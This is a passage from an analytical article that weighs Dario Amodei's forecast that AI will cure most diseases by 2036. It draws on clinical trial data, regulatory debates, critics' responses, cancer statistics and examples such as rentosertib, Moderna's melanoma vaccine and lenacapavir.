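The endpoint problem is smaller for some of the diseases Amodei names in the video. Trials of antidepressants often measure symptoms after six to eight weeks, so they could quickly show that a new drug for depression is much better. Regulators already accept lower LDL cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint for some heart drugs. Trials of ways to prevent Alzheimer's are still slow.

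Teslo also worries that slow trials discourage investment. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumors. Regulators accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumors. The researchers estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produced good drug candidates for every disease, companies might still develop mainly the ones they could test quickly.

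### What regulators could change

Amodei doesn't expect better drugs to be enough on their own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June 2026, he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He also asked for a lighter approach to regulating drugs. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work or won't be safe. OpenAI gives a similar figure, an average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials. Amodei expects AI to bring many more drugs, with larger effects and fewer side effects, and warns that they will "jam or overload" the regulatory system.

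He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of some current tests. AI might help choose the right dose of a drug or predict whether it is poisonous, which could spare companies from testing it on several animal species. Researchers might use existing records in place of some patients in a comparison group. He also wants new surrogate endpoints, especially for aging and brain diseases, and faster approval for treatments that work unusually well.

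Teslo wants surrogate endpoints too, but she thinks institutions are a bigger obstacle than technology. She describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. The science was good enough, she says, but different companies held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the approval process was long and unclear.

Teslo's other main proposal is more and faster early trials. In Australia, most of these can start once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. In the United States, researchers usually have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as well. In informal interviews, people in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones.

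The two sets of reforms are compatible, but Teslo's probably has to come first. Regulators can replace tests with AI predictions only once the predictions are accurate, and AI developers need data from early human trials to make them accurate. Neither plan removes the long wait for trial results in slow diseases unless a surrogate endpoint predicts patients' outcomes, and researchers have to confirm that by following some patients until those outcomes are known.

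### How doctors and drug companies reacted

Critics replied quickly to the November 2026 video, though they disagreed with Amodei to different degrees. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that curing all these diseases in ten years is "impossible", but said in the same post that he was very optimistic about what AI will do for health. He also considers himself a superfan of Demis Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, also called the timeline impossible, as Constantin reported in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (2026).

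Ricks wrote that the prediction would be amazing if it came true but is "not likely", because biology is still "largely a blank page" and companies have to prove in randomized human trials that their drugs work. He is excited about AI in his industry but expects progress to be "steady and incremental".

His post appears in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), a collection of replies. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, chose replies that supported his view, so the collection doesn't show how common each opinion is. Several of the people he quotes expect AI to help. Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an AI bull, thinks that timelines will get a lot shorter but that drug developers can't skip steps such as mouse experiments and manufacturing. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, thinks AI could realistically help turn advanced cancer into a chronic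 disease, as HIV now is for many people.

"Impossible" is hard to defend as a claim about every path that AI and regulation could take, and Topol doesn't try to defend it that way in his short post. It is easier to defend if trials keep their present length. At 7.5 years per drug, a treatment has to enter trials by about May 2029 to reach patients by November 2036. Researchers would have to find treatments for nearly every form of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness in the next two and a half years, and most of those treatments would have to succeed the first time. The treatments would then have to reach patients. Amodei pointed out to Patel that the world has had a polio vaccine for 50 years and still hasn't eradicated polio, though he calls that the hardest kind of case.

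Ricks's "not likely" needs much less to be true. He would be right even if AI doubled the speed of drug development, because that enormous improvement would still leave most of these diseases in place in 2036.

### Whether a cure would justify the pace

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has a different objection. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, 2026), she writes that she carries a genetic mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer to one in four by age 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed at 45. Pierson met Amodei about 15 years ago, when he worked on early cancer detection at Stanford, and he became her mentor. He helped her enter the field and warned her about cancer-screening companies that exaggerated their claims.

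Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, and says that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. She would also want AI development to slow down even if that reduced her own chances. Transformer quotes her as saying she would wait longer for a cure, even if it meant losing her fertility, so that people can approach AI more carefully and "do not lose the things that make cancer worth curing".

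She is answering an argument for building more powerful AI quickly. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology says a cure for cancer is one of the most common reasons he hears for racing toward superintelligence. The argument has force because cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, or nearly ten million a year. If faster AI development would bring a cure one year sooner, slowing development by a year could lead to millions more deaths.

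The harm from delaying AI depends on whether a lack of AI is what's holding up cures. If Teslo is right and trials set the pace, a year's delay in AI might postpone a cure by much less than a year, and governments could save some of that time by reforming trials now. Amodei could accept part of this, since he also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. But he expects AI to bring cures within a decade, and if he is right, a long pause would lead to far more deaths than if Pierson's doubts about a cure are correct.

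## What drugs and disease trends show so far

Some drugs that AI helped discover have been in human trials for years, so researchers can already compare them with other drugs. The best evidence on the diseases themselves is how fast they were declining before AI could have made much difference, along with a few recent treatments that worked unusually well.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

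By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. It can mean that AI chose the drug's target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on), designed the drug, or only predicted how it would behave.

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum reported in *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But approval would be a doubtful first for AI, because biologists already knew the target, and Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the pill, used machine learning together with physics simulations to assess more than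 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

The usual figures on success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes their count. Their broad definition covers drugs and vaccines that AI discovered, older drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and drugs aimed at a target that AI found. The industry rates in the table are from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

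| Trial phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Success rate | Usual industry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | about 40% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets these numbers as a sign that AI makes molecules with better drug properties, which helps in phase 1, but is no better at choosing the right biology to target, which matters most in phase 2. That fits the data, but with only 4 successes in 10 drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The phase 1 advantage is also uncertain. According to the FDA's guide, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, which is within the margin of error for 21 out of 24. Bender and colleagues also object that AI companies have mostly worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

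If the rates in the table are right, about 35% of AI-discovered drugs get through the first two trial phases, compared with 16% to 26% of drugs in general. That would be worth a lot of money and eventually save many lives, but the success rate is only about 1.3 to 2.2 times as high.

A paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited", according to Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have got past phase 2. Some failed earlier. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it never got beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) noted in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

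### Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib deserves the label much more than zasocitinib does, because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients live three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the trial. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

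Insilico Medicine's software searched biological data and published research for possible drug targets and ranked a protein called TNIK first. The company's *AI Meets IPF* explains that cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but nobody had tried a drug against it for fibrosis. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development in about 18 months, then tested the molecule for safety in 78 healthy people.

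*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's first trial in patients, which enrolled 71 people at 22 Chinese hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 17 to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The main endpoint was safety. About 71% of the placebo group had at least one adverse event, compared with 72% to 83% of the groups taking the drug. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

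The exciting result came from a secondary measure, how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease gets worse. That amount rose by an average of 98 ml at the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between the groups at anywhere from just below zero to nearly 250 ml. So the drug may well improve breathing, but chance could also explain the result.

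Insilico began a phase 3 trial in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, it will involve about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers and a year of treatment, with main results due in October 2029. That would be more than six years after the first patient trial began in June 2023. AI helped Insilico find the drug in 18 months, but it hasn't made testing nearly as quick.

### What Claude has done so far

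The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi write in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, that it now takes 10 to 15 years to get a drug from an idea to a pharmacy. They discuss tools from Anthropic that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If trials still took 7.5 years and everything before them went ten times as fast, the total would fall to about eight years.

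The best measured result is for protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. A specialist would usually need weeks or months for each target. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic acknowledges a binder is only a first step toward a drug. Anthropic blocked protein design on its Claude Fable 5 model because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon.

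Anthropic has since worked with six drug developers, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and started its own drug programs. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's scientists also learned from this work how Claude still needs to improve.

None of this tests Amodei's forecast directly. The count by Jayatunga and colleagues ends in 2023, so all of its drugs came from AI much weaker than today's, which is itself weaker than the powerful AI he describes. A future system might be far better at choosing targets. The first good evidence would be higher phase 2 success rates for drugs that researchers began developing with 2026 models. Insilico considers it fast to get from the start of a project to the first human trial in 30 months. At that pace, a project that began in December 2026 would enter phase 1 in mid-2029, and phase 2 results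 would come later.

### Cancer deaths

The American cancer death rate has fallen more slowly than the 2% a year that Amodei gives for the last few decades. It peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34% by 2023, an average of 1.3% a year, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026*. It did fall by about 2% a year in the late 2010s, one of the periods of fastest decline.

The difference grows over time:

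| Yearly decline | Fall after 50 years | Fall after 100 years | Time to a 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 48% | 73% | about 230 years |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 148 years |

If these rates continued, the cancer death rate would be 63% to 78% lower in 2100 than in 2024. So Amodei can reasonably say that science is on track to eliminate most cancer deaths this century, if "most" means more than half. But even a century of progress at either rate, compressed into ten years, would fall short of the 95% reduction in his prediction. To fall 95% in ten years, the death rate would have to drop by about 26% every year.

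The American Cancer Society attributes the past decline in the cancer death rate to less smoking and earlier detection as well as better treatment, so the trend also reflects more than scientific progress. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and only about one in nine does now. That drop prevented a huge number of lung cancers, but smoking can't fall by that much again. Better treatments would have to make up the difference just to keep the death rate falling as fast as it is now.

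Treatment has been improving, though. About 70% of Americans diagnosed with cancer between 2015 and 2021 were expected to survive at least five years, after allowing for other causes of death, compared with about half in the mid-1970s. Some of that gain comes from finding tumors earlier, which can lengthen the time between diagnosis and death without changing when the patient dies. The death rate isn't distorted in this way, and its fall shows that much of the progress is real.

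These rates are adjusted for age. More Americans die of cancer each year than in 1991 because the population has grown and aged. The American Cancer Society expected about 626,000 cancer deaths in 2026.

### New cases of cancer

Amodei's prediction is harder to defend for incidence. The American Cancer Society expected about 2.1 million new diagnoses in 2026, and the overall rate has barely moved in recent years. Breast cancer has been rising by about 1% a year and prostate cancer by about 3% a year since 2014. Colorectal cancer is rising among younger adults. Changes in screening affect some of these numbers, particularly for prostate cancer, but there is no long decline in incidence for AI to speed up, so a 95% cut would require a break with the trend.

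The decline in cervical cancer among young women is the best evidence that such a break is possible. Human papillomavirus, or HPV, causes nearly all cases, and the United States approved a vaccine against it in 2006. Among women aged 20 to 24, the first group to receive the vaccine as girls, the rate of cervical cancer fell 65% between 2012 and 2019. This is close to the kind of prevention Amodei has in mind.

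Cervical cancer is also an unusually easy case, since one virus causes it and researchers knew which one. Even so, the vaccine will take decades to have its full effect, because it works best before people encounter the virus and about half of women with cervical cancer are 50 or older at diagnosis. A similar vaccine for breast or colon cancer could work very well and still leave incidence high in 2036.

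### Moderna's personalized vaccine

The most promising cancer result of 2026 came from intismeran autogene, a vaccine that Moderna and Merck are developing to keep melanoma from returning after surgery. Laboratories compare DNA from each patient's tumor with DNA from their healthy cells. An algorithm then chooses up to 34 mutations that the immune system seems likely to recognize, and Moderna makes an individual batch of mRNA encoding those mutations for each patient. Patients also take Merck's immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda).

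In a phase 2 trial of 157 patients, researchers compared the vaccine plus pembrolizumab against pembrolizumab alone. After five years, adding the vaccine had cut the rate of recurrence or death by about half (hazard ratio 0.51, with a wide margin of error from 0.29 to 0.89). In August 2026 the companies announced that the combination also succeeded in a phase 3 trial of about 1,100 patients. It lengthened both the time patients lived without their cancer returning and the time they lived without it spreading to distant parts of the body. Neither result directly shows that patients live longer overall, but a larger trial confirming a good phase 2 result is strong evidence that the vaccine works.

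AI's role was to choose the mutations. Primack and Rychlewski describe the trial as perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI in medicine, but say it is more about decisions for individual patients than about developing drugs. When people on X said that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines, Transformer called this "a huge stretch". Moderna and Merck announced their first phase 2 results in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

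Still, the vaccine supports the idea in Amodei's essay that AI should let many more people get treatments fitted to their tumor's genes, which doctors can already provide at great expense. The vaccine is a modest version of this, with software choosing the mutations for each patient. But melanoma usually has many mutations to choose from, and cancers with fewer may be harder to treat this way. Although the vaccine seems to halve recurrences, it took seven years from the start of the phase 2 trial in 2019 to get a phase 3 result.

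### Infectious disease

Amodei's forecast looks most plausible for infectious disease. The drug lenacapavir, for example, prevents HIV with one injection every six months. In a trial of more than 5,300 young women and girls in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it caught HIV, while 16 of the 1,068 assigned a standard daily pill did. The benefit was so clear that the researchers ended the blinded part of the trial early, in June 2024, almost three years after the trial began. The FDA approved the injection for HIV prevention a year later.

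AI played little part in developing lenacapavir, but the drug shows how effective HIV prevention can be even without a vaccine. Its impact will depend on its price, which is listed at about $28,000 a year in the United States. Generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027, which gives some support to Amodei's hope that new medicine can reach poor people quickly.

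AI has played a much larger part in developing new antibiotics, though these drugs are far from reaching patients. In August 2025, James Collins's laboratory at MIT reported using generative AI to propose more than 36 million possible compounds. In one part of the project, the researchers made and tested 22 of them, and six worked well against drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. The best cleared a skin infection in mice. Another compound worked against drug-resistant gonorrhea, also in mice, but many compounds that cure mice fail in people. Drug-resistant bacteria are the exception Amodei allowed for when he wrote "nearly all" infectious disease.

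Measles poses a different problem for the forecast because it has returned in the United States despite an effective vaccine. Two doses are about 97% effective, and the country declared the disease eliminated in 2000. In 2025 it had more than 2,000 cases, the most since 1992, and three people died. It recorded more than 1,000 cases in the first two months of 2026. Most patients were unvaccinated. About 95% of people in a community need to be immune to stop measles from spreading, but only about 92.5% of American kindergartners had received both doses in the 2024–25 school year.

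In 2024, Amodei worried that some people might refuse the benefits of AI as some now refuse vaccines. He called this the "opt-out problem", but took comfort that most people eventually adopt new technology when the choice is theirs. Adoption by most people would be enough for a heart drug but not for measles, where a refusal rate of 8% can keep the disease spreading and endanger babies too young for the vaccine. A better vaccine wouldn't fix this unless more people agreed to take it.

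### Genetic disease and mental illness

In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby named KJ Muldoon a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. He had CPS1 deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and often kills infants. The team designed, tested and manufactured the treatment in about six months. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, though doctors will have to follow him for years to learn how well it lasts. In February 2026 the FDA did something close to what Amodei wants by publishing draft guidance on approving such treatments from evidence in a handful of patients, if the treatment acts on a known cause of the disease and the patients clearly improve. This could help with thousands of disorders too rare for a large trial. However, the liver is the easiest organ to reach because the fatty particles that carry the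 editor collect there naturally. The rare childhood muscular dystrophies that Anthropic has chosen for its own programs will be a harder test because they affect muscles throughout the body.

The evidence for Amodei's forecast is weakest for mental illness. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who ran the US National Institute of Mental Health for 13 years, said in 2017 that the institute had spent about $20 billion and produced many good papers on genes and brains without reducing suicides or hospital stays. Doctors still diagnose depression and schizophrenia from symptoms because no blood test or scan can confirm either one, so patients with the same diagnosis may have different illnesses. Researchers also can't reliably test in animals whether a drug will work. Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug that the FDA approved in 2024, exists because researchers in the 1990s noticed that one of its ingredients,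 then in trials for Alzheimer's, also reduced psychotic symptoms. Weeks after the approval, emraclidine, which acts on one of the same receptors, failed in two phase 2 trials. Cobenfy's success does support Amodei's view that people can find treatments without fully understanding a disease. But even with a working drug to learn from, researchers could not predict whether a similar one would help, and an AI would have the same trouble until someone collected better data on what causes the illness.
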